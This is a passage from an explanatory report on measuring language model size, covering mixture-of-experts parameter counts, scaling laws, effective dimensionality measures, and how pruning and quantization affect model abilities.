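A popular shortcut estimates quality instead of cost. It says that an MoE model performs about as well as a dense model whose size is the geometric mean of the total and active counts. For the trillion-parameter example:

√(1,000 billion × 32 billion) ≈ 179 billion

People who run open-weight models on their own computers share the rule in online forums, usually without a source or an experiment to support it. They disagree about whether it holds. One user says that the Qwen 3.5 model with 122 billion total and 10 billion active parameters performs about as well as the dense 27-billion-parameter model of the same generation, whereas the rule predicts that it would match a dense model with 35 billion. Another says that the rule is years old and no longer relevant.

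A similar square root appears in Li, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts*. They had to decide how much text to train eight small MoE models on, and chose five tokens per "effective" parameter. Effective size here is simply the number they used to set the training budget:

effective = always-active parameters + expert parameters × √(k / number of experts)

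If all the parameters were in the experts, this formula would equal the geometric mean. Parameters that are always active make the result smaller than that mean. If the trillion-parameter model has 11.4 billion of them and 988.6 billion in experts, with 8 of 384 experts running, the formula gives 154 billion, compared with 179 billion from the forum rule. Li, Sui and colleagues justify the square root by the intuition that capacity should grow more slowly than the number of expert parameters but faster than the active count. Their experiments test a change to the experts' internal arithmetic, not the square-root discount, so the paper is not evidence for either version.

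### What the scaling experiments found

Liew and colleagues credit Clark and colleagues (2022) with one of the first scaling laws for MoE models, in which loss depended on model size and the number of experts. Later work added the amount of training data and separated total from active parameters.

Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, ran more than 280 experiments with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters. They fitted one formula to dense and MoE models together:

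L = a × Ê^δ × N^(α + γ ln Ê) + b × Ê^ω × D^(β + ζ ln Ê) + c

N is the number of active parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and Ê is an adjusted count of the experts. This formula extends the Chinchilla law by letting both the size term and the data term change with the number of experts. The benefit of adding experts therefore depends on the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens.

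Ludziejewski and colleagues found that an MoE model can be a better choice than a dense model even when memory is limited. This is surprising because MoE models are usually thought to save arithmetic but use more memory. The reason is easiest to see when both models have the same total number of parameters. A dense model with 8 billion parameters and an MoE model with 8 billion total and 2 billion active take up the same space, but the MoE model can train on four times as much text for the same compute. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) makes this kind of comparison, holding both total parameters and training compute equal. The advantage depends on having the extra text, or on being able to reuse the old text without much loss.

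Abnar and colleagues (2025) found that, for a fixed training budget, the best sparsity rises with the model's total size. Their scaling law expresses sparsity as a single ratio. Liew and colleagues object that using 8 experts out of 128 gives the same ratio as using 16 out of 256, but the two may not perform equally well.

Li, Rothermel and colleagues isolated the effect of idle parameters most directly. In more than 2,000 training runs, they held the arithmetic per token fixed at each model size and varied the number and width of the experts. The number ranged from 2 to 1,024, and the width from that of a full feed-forward network down to one sixty-fourth of it. The models had 10 million to 300 million active parameters and up to 6.6 billion in total. At every active size, adding idle experts lowered the loss, even when the experts held 128 times as many parameters as a token used. They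 looked for a point where adding experts stops helping but didn't reach one.

A control experiment supports the view that the extra parameters themselves cause the gain. When Li, Rothermel and colleagues split a dense model's feed-forward network into two, four or eight pieces and ran all of them, the loss went up. Splitting the network doesn't help unless the total number of parameters also increases. MoE models generally beat dense ones, but not with 10 million or 20 million active parameters. These small models behaved like the larger ones once they had 20 times or 5 times as much text, so the shortfall seems to have come from too little training data for so many experts.

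Theoretical work by He and colleagues supports this, though only for a much simpler layer in which each expert can output just one fixed number. Averaging such experts in fixed proportions only gives another fixed number. With a router that picks K of them for each input, enough experts can approximate any continuous function within a bounded range, even if K stays fixed. But with d input dimensions, the error bound shrinks only in inverse proportion to the d-th root of the sparsity. In ten dimensions, halving the bound takes about a thousand times as many experts.

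Liew and colleagues compared the two counts as predictors. They trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on a fixed amount of text and checked how much of the variation in loss each count explained. Total parameters alone explained 93%, and active parameters alone explained 64%. Total parameters and sparsity together explained 98%. These percentages depend on which models went into the sample, so they don't carry over to another set of models. The law they recommend is

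L ∝ total^−0.052 × experts^0.023 × chosen^−0.018

For a given total parameter count, then, a model does better with fewer, larger experts and more of them active per token. This fits Li, Rothermel and colleagues' finding that adding experts always helped, because they let the total grow. As a check, Liew and colleagues trained models with 8 of 128 experts active and models with 16 of 256 active, matched for total size and training text. The models with 128 experts had the lower loss throughout, as the law predicts.

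The law can also test the geometric-mean rule by estimating the size of a dense model with the same loss as the trillion-parameter model, which runs 8 of its 384 experts. One could make that model dense by running all 384 experts and shrinking it until the loss matched, or by keeping 8 experts and dropping the rest from the design. The first method gives a dense size equal to the total divided by the sparsity to the power 0.35, or about 260 billion parameters. The second uses a power of 0.44 and gives about 180 billion. The forum rule's estimate of 179 billion is at the bottom of that range, so the rule is a better guess than its origins suggest. But this test extends the law to a model more than 300 times as large as any used to fit it. It also assumes that the dense model trains on the same number of tokens, which at 180 billion parameters would take more than five times as much compute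 as training the original model.

### Equal counts, different abilities

Two models can match in both counts and still perform differently. Elango and colleagues compress each token's list to a quarter of its length before sending it to the experts. Each expert is then a quarter of the size, so the model can have four times as many and run four times as many for about the same cost. They trained this design and a standard MoE model on 300 billion tokens:

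| Model | Total | Active | MMLU-Pro | Maths | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 94.4 billion | 8.47 billion | 29.3 | 64.4 | 40.3 |
| Compressed, more experts running | 94.8 billion | 8.44 billion | 34.9 | 64.9 | 41.5 |
| Compressed, same number running | 94.8 billion | 5.62 billion | 34.8 | 63.6 | 40.7 |

On MMLU-Pro, a hard multi-subject exam, the new design gained more than five points with the same total and active parameter counts. It kept nearly all of that gain with a third fewer active parameters. Elango and colleagues convert such gains into an "effective parameter multiplier", which treats two models as equal if they get the same score on MMLU, the easier exam. They estimate that a trillion-parameter model with this design would match a standard one with 1.35 trillion parameters. That estimate relies on a line fitted to dense models of at most 32 billion parameters,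 so it is much less certain than the measured gains.

The last two rows differ only in the number of running experts, so comparing them may also suggest which abilities depend on total parameters and which on active ones. Elango and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different type of model, trained on 1 trillion tokens. With the total fixed at 72.8 billion parameters, reducing active parameters from 8.02 billion to 5.91 billion lowered scores by 3.2 points in maths, 2.0 in code, 1.6 on MMLU-Pro and 0.8 on MMLU. Maths and code seem to depend more on active parameters than exam knowledge does. However, the differences are small, and in the run shown in the table, MMLU fell by about as much as maths.

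Factual recall depends more on the total parameter count. Before post-training, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash answered 42% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual recall, while V4-Flash, with half the total and a similar active count, answered 30%. V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion total parameters, answered 55%. On the coding test HumanEval, V4.1-Flash scored 79% and V4-Pro scored 77%. The models also differ in design and training text, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

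Post-training can affect performance more than either parameter count. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that in July 2026 new fine-tuning lifted V4-Flash past V4-Pro on independent tests without changing its 284 billion total or 13 billion active parameters. Under the geometric-mean rule, V4-Flash is equivalent to a dense model with 61 billion parameters and V4-Pro to one with 280 billion. V4.1-Flash, equivalent to 94 billion, later scored 31% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a command-line coding test, while V4-Pro scored 12% in DeepSeek's comparison. The rule may work fairly well for models trained in the same way, but it works poorly across releases only months apart.

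### Looped models and lookup tables

MoE models have many parameters but use few of them at a time. A looped model instead reuses its parameters by sending each token through the same layers several times. Excluding embeddings, a looped model with 1 billion parameters that makes four passes needs about 8 billion FLOP per token, as much as a dense model with 4 billion parameters, but takes up only 2 gigabytes at 16 bits. Its parameter count accurately measures storage but understates computation fourfold. The formula 6 × parameters × training tokens also underestimates training compute fourfold unless one multiplies by the number of passes. If the number of passes can vary from one question to the next, the parameter count doesn't determine computation per token.

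Lookup tables, such as the token embeddings in every language model, can add billions of parameters without noticeably increasing computation, because reading a row takes almost no arithmetic however many rows there are. Google's Gemma 3n, a 2025 family of models for phones and laptops, has extra tables that supply each layer with additional numbers for every token. Its E4B version has about 8 billion parameters, but the tables can stay outside the main processor's fast memory, which then needs room for only about 4 billion. The E stands for "effective", which here refers to memory use, not performance.

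DeepSeek's Engram, which is part of V4.1-Flash, looks up short sequences instead of single tokens. According to the software company Helix, these sequences are two, three or four tokens long, and Engram's 196 billion parameters are split equally between two modules at layers 1 and 14. Because the text determines which rows the model looks up, the tables don't have to occupy a graphics chip's scarce memory. LMSYS (2026) moved them to the server's ordinary memory in a test with four Nvidia GB300 chips. The model generated text at a comparable speed, and the chips had 36% more room for the stored attention data of ongoing conversations. All 28 test outputs matched those from the original arrangement.

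Tables of this kind make even the total count ambiguous. DeepSeek advertises V4.1-Flash as a 552-billion-parameter model, but including Engram raises the total to 748 billion and lowers the active share from 2.9% to 2.1%. Raschka leaves such tables out of the ratio, including those in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. That model has a 125-billion-parameter core, another 51 billion parameters in lookup tables, and 4 billion in a component that predicts several tokens ahead, so its total is either 125 billion or 180 billion, depending on whether these additions are counted.

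## Effective dimensionality: how many parameters the data determine

Training data may determine only some of a model's parameters, or only certain combinations of them. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, give a toy example with 1,000 parameters. The first hundred must add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. Raising one parameter and lowering another in the same group by the same amount leaves the result just as good. Moving the parameters in 990 of the 1,000 independent directions therefore makes no difference, and the model behaves as if it had ten parameters.

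Some directions in a neural network's parameter space matter more than others. The network's effective dimensionality is the number of independent directions that the training data determine. Researchers have several ways to estimate this number or similar quantities, and the results are usually far below the nominal parameter count.

### MacKay's formula

The loss is like the height of a landscape in which each point is a setting of the parameters and the trained model is at the bottom of a valley. The data determine the parameters closely in directions where the ground rises steeply, and barely constrain them where it stays flat. A model with k parameters has k perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature λ. These curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.

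David MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, compares each curvature with a constant α. This is the strength of a penalty that pulls every parameter towards zero, whatever the data. The formula, which MacKay credits to earlier work by Gull, is

effective number of parameters = sum of λ / (λ + α) over all k directions

A direction counts as almost 1 if its curvature is much larger than α, and as almost 0 if it is much smaller. Here is the sum for a model with four parameters:

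| Curvature λ | Contribution with α = 1 | Contribution with α = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.909 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.091 |
| Total | 2.41 | 2.99 |

With α = 1, the data determine about 2.4 of the four parameters. Weakening the penalty to 0.1 raises this to 3.0. Ten times as much data of the same kind would have the same effect, because the loss here is a sum over examples and every curvature would be ten times as large. The effective number therefore depends on the data and the penalty as well as the model.

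The effective number of parameters also measures how much noise a model will fit by mistake. In ordinary regression, each parameter lets the curve bend towards some of the noise, so 100 measurements and four parameters leave a total squared error of about 96 times the noise variance. MacKay showed that one should subtract the effective number from 100 instead, which gives 97.6 in the example. Parameters that the data don't determine absorb almost no noise, so adding them can be harmless. When MacKay fitted curves to 37 data points, adding terms to a polynomial eventually brought a growing penalty for complexity. This didn't happen when he added more overlapping bump-shaped curves to a different model, because they hardly changed what that model could predict.

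### Double descent

In some experiments, test error falls as a model gains parameters, rises to a peak near the point where the model can just fit every training example, and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent. Statisticians traditionally expected a U-shape instead, because a very small model misses real patterns and a very large one fits noise. Double descent therefore makes parameter count look like a poor measure of complexity.

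*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) used MacKay's formula to explain double descent. They trained ResNet18, an image-recognition network, at many widths on photographs in 100 categories, and test loss showed a double descent. Among the networks with a training loss below 0.1, effective dimensionality, computed from the training data alone, had a correlation of 0.94 with test loss. Past the peak, wider networks had more parameters but a lower effective dimensionality. Their explanation is that a network only just large enough to fit the data needs very precise parameter settings, which makes the valley steep in many directions. A wider network can fit the same data in more ways, and training tends to find flatter valleys.

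In a smaller experiment, Maddox and colleagues trained a classifier with 2,181 parameters on 1,000 points, then moved its parameters along the 500 flattest directions by about half the length of the parameter vector. The classifier still gave every point the same label as before. A move about a hundredth of that size along the three steepest directions visibly changed the boundary between the classes.

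The double-descent result has limits. The estimate for each ResNet used only the 100 largest curvatures, each of which contributes less than 1, so the total could not exceed 100. The estimate can rank networks of the same design, but it isn't a literal count of the parameters in use. A much cruder measure, the logarithm of a quantity computed from the parameters alone, did about as well. It had the higher correlation in three of six comparisons, although Maddox and colleagues found it sensitive to which models they compared. The double-descent result also holds only for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. Large language models normally finish pretraining far from that point, with a loss of around 2 in the Chinchilla examples.

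### A second way to count

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) re-examine the 2019 experiments in which Belkin and colleagues found double descent outside neural networks. They argue that the curve appears in these cases because the experiments add parameters in two different ways, one after the other.

Decision trees show this most clearly. A tree sorts examples into groups, called leaves, and predicts the average of each group. Curth and colleagues first added leaves to a single tree until it could grow no further. After that, they could add parameters only by averaging several trees. Adding leaves produced the usual first descent and rise, and adding trees produced the second descent. When they switched from leaves to trees earlier, the peak moved or disappeared.

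A similar switch is hidden in linear regression. With 10,000 training examples and 20,000 features, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, and the standard method picks the set whose coefficients are smallest overall. Curth and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to combining the features into 10,000 new ones, without using the values to be predicted, and then fitting 10,000 coefficients. Adding more features improves the combinations but doesn't increase the number of fitted coefficients.

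Curth and colleagues also proposed a new way to count parameters. All of these methods predict by taking a weighted sum of the training answers. The effective number of parameters is the sum of the squared weights, averaged over the test inputs and multiplied by the number of training examples. A method that copies the answer of the nearest example out of 10,000 has 10,000 effective parameters, while one that averages the nearest 100 has 100. Averaging more trees spreads the weight over more examples, so the effective count falls as the nominal count rises. When they plotted test error against the effective count, the second descent disappeared, leaving a U-shaped curve.

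Curth and colleagues also dispute part of the earlier explanation. Maddox and colleagues reported that MacKay's number followed double descent in linear regression too. Curth and colleagues calculate that, as the penalty shrinks to zero, MacKay's number stays equal to the number of training examples once parameters outnumber examples. A fixed positive penalty wouldn't make it fall either, because adding a feature to a linear regression can only raise the curvatures or leave them unchanged. The fall Maddox and colleagues saw in their linear example presumably depends on some other detail of the setup.

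MacKay's number describes a model's behaviour on inputs it has already seen. *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, which MacKay wrote in 1992, raises a version of this problem. It discusses a formula by Moody that used the same effective number to predict test error, and warns that the formula's assumption of familiar inputs breaks down for models with too many parameters. The count proposed by Curth and colleagues avoids the problem, but it applies to models that predict by a simple weighted sum of training answers, which most neural networks don't do. Curth and colleagues left open whether their explanation extends to deep networks.

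### Intrinsic dimension

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues asked how few adjustable numbers are enough to train a network. Their method starts from the network's initial parameters and picks d random directions in parameter space. Training then changes only d numbers, which say how far to move in each direction:

parameters = initial parameters + (fixed random matrix × d trainable numbers)

They repeat this with larger values of d until the network reaches 90% of the score from ordinary training. The smallest d that works is the intrinsic dimension. In the toy problem with 1,000 parameters, it is 10, as expected. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) gives an exact definition based on the number of parameters minus the dimension of the set of perfect solutions.

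A network with 199,210 parameters needed only about 750 trainable numbers to recognise handwritten digits at the 90% level. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues then tested 20 networks of the same type. The largest had 24.1 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the number they needed to train (the intrinsic dimension) varied by a factor of only 1.33, and some of that may have been noise. Almost every added parameter just added a direction in which the parameters could vary without affecting performance. A network designed for images, with 44,426 parameters, needed about 290 trainable numbers, so the intrinsic dimension depends on the network's design as well as the task.

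The measured dimension also depends heavily on the 90% target. When Li, Farkhoor and colleagues required networks to match the full performance of ordinary training, the dimension varied widely and was sometimes almost as high as the parameter count. Training can reach most of that performance by adjusting very few numbers, even when the last few percentage points require a great many.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to pretrained language models. They adapted four models to two tasks: judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, with about 3,700 training examples, and judging whether two questions mean the same thing, with about 363,000.

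| Model | Numbers needed for sentences | Numbers needed for questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large has about 355 million parameters, but training only 207 numbers, which fit in less than a kilobyte, gave 90% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on the sentence task. That target is lenient for a question with two possible answers. If full fine-tuning reaches 90% accuracy, the target is 81%, and random guessing gives about 50%.

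This result concerns adaptation, not pretraining. The 207 numbers specify how to change a model whose 355 million parameters already encode what it learned about language, and they are useless without those parameters. When Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model, they found that each task needed fewer numbers as pretraining went on. Larger pretrained models also tended to need fewer. A more natural reading of these trends is that a model that has learned more in pretraining needs less adjustment for a new task. If intrinsic dimension instead measured how much a model had learned, the trends would mean that models learn less as they grow and train.

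### The local learning coefficient

MacKay's formula relies on curvature, which can mislead when different parameter settings give the same predictions. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics associated with Sumio Watanabe, deals with models of this kind. The simplest example is

y = abx

In the model y = abx, only the product of the parameters a and b affects the output. If the data lie on the line y = 6x, then a = 2 and b = 3 fit perfectly, and so do a = 0.1 and b = 60. The settings that fit perfectly form a curve instead of a single point.

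Suppose the loss is (ab − 6)², and one tolerates a loss of up to 0.01. The product must then lie within 0.1 of 6, so the acceptable settings form a thin strip along the curve. Cutting the tolerance a hundredfold, to 0.0001, makes the strip ten times narrower but no shorter, so its area falls tenfold. In a model where both parameters matter separately, the acceptable region would shrink tenfold in both directions, and its area would fall a hundredfold. The local learning coefficient is the exponent in this relationship:

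volume of acceptable settings ∝ tolerance^coefficient

An ordinary model with d parameters has a coefficient of d/2, so doubling the coefficient gives an effective parameter count. The coefficient is 1 for the ordinary two-parameter model and ½ for y = abx, so y = abx has one effective parameter.

MacKay's formula is less reliable here. At a = 2 and b = 3, the curvatures are 26 and 0, while at a = 0.1 and b = 60 they are about 7,200 and 0. The two models make identical predictions because ab = 6 in both, but with α = 100 the effective number of parameters is 0.21 for the first and 0.99 for the second. If the correct product is zero, a and b can both be zero, and both curvatures are then zero. The formula gives an effective number of zero in that case, even though the data still determine the product. The learning coefficient is ½ in all three cases.

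### Description length and compressibility

The coefficient also has a meaning in terms of information. The minimum description length principle compares models by how briefly one can describe the model and then the data with its help. A complex model costs more to describe but may shorten the description of the data. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, prove that, under certain conditions, there is a code for which the cost beyond the shortest possible description of the data is approximately

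extra length ≈ coefficient × log(number of examples)

With a million examples, this is about 10 bits for y = abx and 20 bits for an ordinary two-parameter model, ignoring smaller terms. The formula also shows why the best complexity depends on the amount of data. Suppose one solution has a coefficient that is lower by 10 than another's, but a loss that is higher by 0.01 per example. The simpler solution gives the shorter description up to about 9,100 examples, and beyond that the more complex one does.

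The same reasoning suggests that models with a higher coefficient should be harder to compress, because their parameters need more precise values. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same text in the same order. The models had 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and were tested at points between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. The researchers rounded each model's parameters to evenly spaced values and found the fewest values that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. They estimated the coefficient separately, by randomly nudging the trained parameters and measuring the average rise in loss.

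As predicted, the number of values a model needed rose with its estimated coefficient. For a large part of each model's training, a straight line accounted for at least 98% of the variation. This close fit is not decisive, because both quantities generally rise during training, and plotting the number of values against the training step gives similar curves. The tolerated loss increase of 0.5 is also large, about nine times the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, although other tolerances gave similar patterns. Another compression method, which replaces large matrices with products of smaller ones, mostly showed the expected trend, but it levelled off late in training for the largest model.

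The absolute values are much less trustworthy than the trend. Urdshals and colleagues call their own estimates unrealistic, because they were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters. Under their formula and settings, an estimate of 100 means the random nudges raised the loss by 3.3 on average, so the method was sampling models far worse than the trained one. The estimates also change with the settings, so they compare them only across the training of a single model. The theory doesn't yet explain what post-training adds.

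### Effective size as a practical measure

A model has no single effective size that a developer could publish beside its parameter count, and even the term has more than one definition. *Effective dimension of machine learning models* (2021) uses a different one, based on how much changing the parameters changes the model's predictions. With enough data, and if every direction in parameter space has some effect on the predictions, this measure is close to the full parameter count. It is also hard to calculate directly for large models.

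Unlike the parameter count, effective size is known only after training, because every version of it depends on the trained parameters or on the results of training. Measuring it also takes computing time, about 3.5 hours on an Nvidia H200 chip for one estimate of the learning coefficient of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model in the earlier table, has about 400 times as many parameters, and nobody has shown that the estimates remain meaningful at that scale.

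These measures are most useful for comparing similar models that already exist. Among image networks that fit their training data equally well, lower effective dimensionality was associated with better results on new images, even when the parameter counts were equal. For a fixed number of parameters, deeper networks did better than wide, shallow ones and had lower effective dimensionality. Curth and colleagues found a similar pattern in boosted trees, which add small trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. Of the versions that fit the training data perfectly, the one with the lowest effective parameter count on the test inputs also had the lowest test error, and that count could be calculated without the test answers. In Aghajanyan and colleagues' pretraining run, checkpoints with a lower intrinsic dimension scored better on the tasks and had a smaller gap between training and test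 accuracy. All of these comparisons concern performance on a given task, and none tested whether effective size predicts a frontier model's broad capabilities.

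## Pruning and quantization: how far models can be compressed

Compressing a trained model is a direct way to test how many of its parameters it needs. Pruning removes parameters, singly or in whole blocks, while quantization keeps all of them but stores each with fewer bits. Recent models often keep most of their performance on some tests after losing a quarter or even half of their parameters. The nominal count therefore seems to overstate how many parameters a model needs, by an amount that depends on which ones are removed and which tests are run afterwards.

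### How pruning works

To prune a model, a developer scores its individual weights, neurons, layers or experts by importance, then removes those with the lowest scores. Further training can repair some of the damage.

The simplest way to score individual weights for pruning is by their magnitude, because a weight close to zero adds almost nothing to a neuron's total. Other methods use the curvature of the loss to find weights that can change without increasing the loss much. SparseGPT (2023) and Wanda (2024) made pruning individual weights practical for large language models because they score and remove weights without retraining the model from scratch.

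Removing a single weight means setting it to zero. The matrix keeps its shape, so the computer has to record which positions are zero. If half the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model are zero, the other half take up 70 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and a one-bit marker for every position adds 8.75 gigabytes. One could fairly say the resulting model has 70 billion parameters or 35 billion.

Removing whole layers leaves a model that is simpler to store, but the method is cruder because it deletes all of a layer's attention and feed-forward matrices at once. The developer can delete layers one by one, each time choosing the layer whose removal does the least harm to next-token prediction.

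For experts, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, proposed a score that takes the router into account:

score = average of (router's weight × size of the expert's output) over the tokens sent to that expert

Suppose one expert handles 1,000 tokens of sample text and contributes 0.2 to each, while another handles only 10 tokens but contributes 3 to each. A method that counts tokens would remove the second expert, whereas REAP removes the first because it contributes less per token. REAP therefore keeps experts that are rarely used but contribute a lot when they are. The router still picks the same number of experts for each token from those that remain, so the active parameter count hardly changes.

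The sample text, known as calibration data, therefore partly determines what the model loses. The expert-removal results below involve no repair training, so a developer who paid for it could probably get better results.

### Which parts a model can lose

In *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, Song and Zheng (2026) compared three kinds of pruning on three MoE models, using two maths tests and two coding tests. They measured coverage, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts (2,048 for maths and 512 for code). The table gives the results for two of the models.

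| Part removed | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B: parameters left | Coverage kept | GLM-4.7-Flash: parameters left | Coverage kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half the experts | 18.5 billion | 100.6% | 16.1 billion | 100.4% |
| Half the feed-forward width | 18.5 billion | 48.4% | 15.8 billion | 18.8% |
| Half the layers | not matched | 9.4% | not matched | 5.4% |

Removing experts and narrowing the feed-forward networks left almost the same total number of parameters, but the results were very different. Narrowing also cuts the parameters used for each token, to 2.4 billion in the Qwen model, while removing experts barely changes that number. Removing experts did more harm to the third model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which began to lose coverage at milder levels of pruning. Removing layers did the most harm. The full Qwen model solved 29 of 30 problems from the AIME, a competition for strong school mathematicians,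 but it solved only three with 30% of its layers removed.

Lasby and colleagues removed half the experts from two much larger models. The table gives scores in percent and compares REAP with the simpler method of removing the experts that handle the fewest tokens.

| Model | Coding | SWE-bench Verified | Tool use | Multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2, complete | 63.1 | 55.4 | 66.6 | 78.0 |
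| Half removed by REAP | 62.4 | 57.6 | 56.4 | 64.3 |
| Half removed by token count | 5.6 | 0.0 | 21.8 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, complete | 63.6 | 54.0 | 69.0 | 75.0 |
| Half removed by REAP | 61.9 | 52.2 | 67.4 | 69.2 |
| Half removed by token count | 1.0 | 0.0 | 19.7 | 50.6 |

Kimi K2 did slightly better on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, after half its experts were removed. But the pruned model lost 10 points on tool use and 14 on multiple-choice questions. Its score on tool-use tasks with several turns of conversation fell from 35.5% to 16.4%.

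The choice of which experts to remove matters as much as the number removed. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) reports coding scores for the 107-billion-parameter model GLM-4.5-Air at three levels of pruning. At the mildest level, the model scored 22% when experts were removed at random and 64% when they were removed using the pruning method REAP. At the most severe level, it scored 0.5% with random removal and 50% with REAP.

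Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, removed individual neurons inside the experts of six models. With a quarter of these neurons removed, the models kept 91% to 98% of their performance. With half removed, four models kept 83% to 88%, but the other two kept only 61% and 66%, so the share of neurons that can be removed without a large loss in performance varies by model.

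### Losses that average scores hide

Lasby and colleagues found that pruned models kept most of their coding ability but got worse at multiple-choice questions. *Prune, Don't Merge* (Rasymas and Kvedaras, 2026) reports nearly the opposite for REAP on tasks from the web-hosting company Hostinger. With half its experts removed, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters kept 99% of its performance on simple classification and extraction, such as finding a brand name in a description, but only 70% on writing tasks. Most of the loss on marketing emails came from broken formats, including invalid code and text that never ended. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, an Nvidia model of the same size, kept 80% on the simple tasks and 43% on the writing tasks.

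Differences in calibration data explain part of the conflict. For the coding tests, Lasby and colleagues chose which experts to prune by running code through the model. When they used general web text instead, coding accuracy collapsed, and several pruned models could no longer write coherent output. Zhou and colleagues saw the same effect in Qwen3-30B-A3B after removing half the neurons in its experts. The pruned model scored 0.6% on the coding test HumanEval when calibrated on text from eleven domains, but 63% when calibrated on five domains that involve writing out answers. With the five-domain calibration, it still kept 80% of its multiple-choice performance.

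The tests also differ in how much knowledge they require. Deciding whether a description mentions colours takes little, while an exam on many subjects may draw on many different experts. Lasby and colleagues' multiple-choice scores improved only slightly when they calibrated on general text, so broad knowledge seems hard to preserve whatever text is used. Rare facts may be especially likely to be lost unnoticed, because few calibration texts will contain any given fact and few tests will cover it.

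Multiple-choice tests can also hide damage, because they supply the right answer and the model only has to rank it above the other options. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) reports that OLMoE, a small open MoE model, kept more than 90% of its multiple-choice accuracy after losing a quarter of its experts, but only 5% of its score on school maths problems and none of its score on HumanEval. Some of the multiple-choice score also comes from guessing. The three models in the study kept between 79% and 93% of their margin above chance.

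In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used Wanda to set half the weights of Qwen3-8B to zero, then had the pruned model answer the same questions both by picking from a list and by writing out the answer. Its accuracy in writing out answers fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili, so an English-only test would have missed nearly all the damage. For 39% of the Swahili questions and 12% of the English questions that the original model could answer both ways, the pruned model could still pick the right answer but no longer wrote it out.

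Much of that knowledge was still in the model. In these cases the model typically ranked the first token of the right answer third or fourth. Across all the languages in a smaller test, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model always chose its top-ranked token, but the chance that at least one of ten sampled answers was right fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. A single worked example in the prompt cut the loss in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5. Smaller Qwen models more often lost the ability to recognise the answer too, and sampling recovered few of the failures in Bengali and Telugu.

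Coverage does not account for the computation that repeated sampling requires. Song and Zheng calculated how many attempts the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model needs to reach 90% of its original coverage on the AIME. The complete model needs 20, and the model with half its experts needs 22. With 80% of its experts removed, it needs 1,319 attempts and about 60 times as many tokens. Removing that many experts saves memory, but getting a right answer then takes far more computation.

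Pruning can also damage long-context ability and safety behaviour without anyone noticing. If the calibration text contains no long documents or harmful requests, pruning may remove the parts of the model that handle them, and average scores on short maths, coding and exam questions would not reveal the damage.

### How quantization works

Quantization reduces the storage a model needs without changing its parameter count. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, 70 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits.

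Four bits can represent only 16 values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7. The computer therefore stores a scale for each group of weights and multiplies by it to recover approximate values. If the largest weight in a group is 0.7, the scale is 0.1. A weight of 0.23 is stored as 2, which the computer reads back as 0.2, and a weight of 0.04 is stored as 0. If the group also contained an unusually large weight of 7, the scale would be 1, and the 0.23 would become 0 too. Small groups limit how many weights one large weight can affect. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) gives 128 weights as the typical group size. Storing a 16-bit scale for each group of that size would add about 1 gigabyte to the 35.

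Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished model. Methods such as GPTQ run sample text through the model and choose the rounding that least changes each layer's output. Quantization-aware training instead rounds the weights each time the model makes a prediction during training, so that it learns values that still work after rounding.

Companies already distribute very large models at 4 bits. Mistral offers Mistral Large 3 in this form, and Lasby and colleagues pruned a 4-bit version of Kimi K2 published by Red Hat AI. With half its experts removed, Kimi K2 has about 520 billion parameters, which take up roughly 260 gigabytes at 4 bits, about an eighth of what the complete model needs at 16 bits.

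### Low precision as a smaller model

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits. Most of them were small, with 30 million to 220 million parameters. The results fitted a simple rule, in which training with fewer bits has the same effect on the loss as having fewer parameters:

effective parameters = parameters × (1 − e^(−bits / γ))

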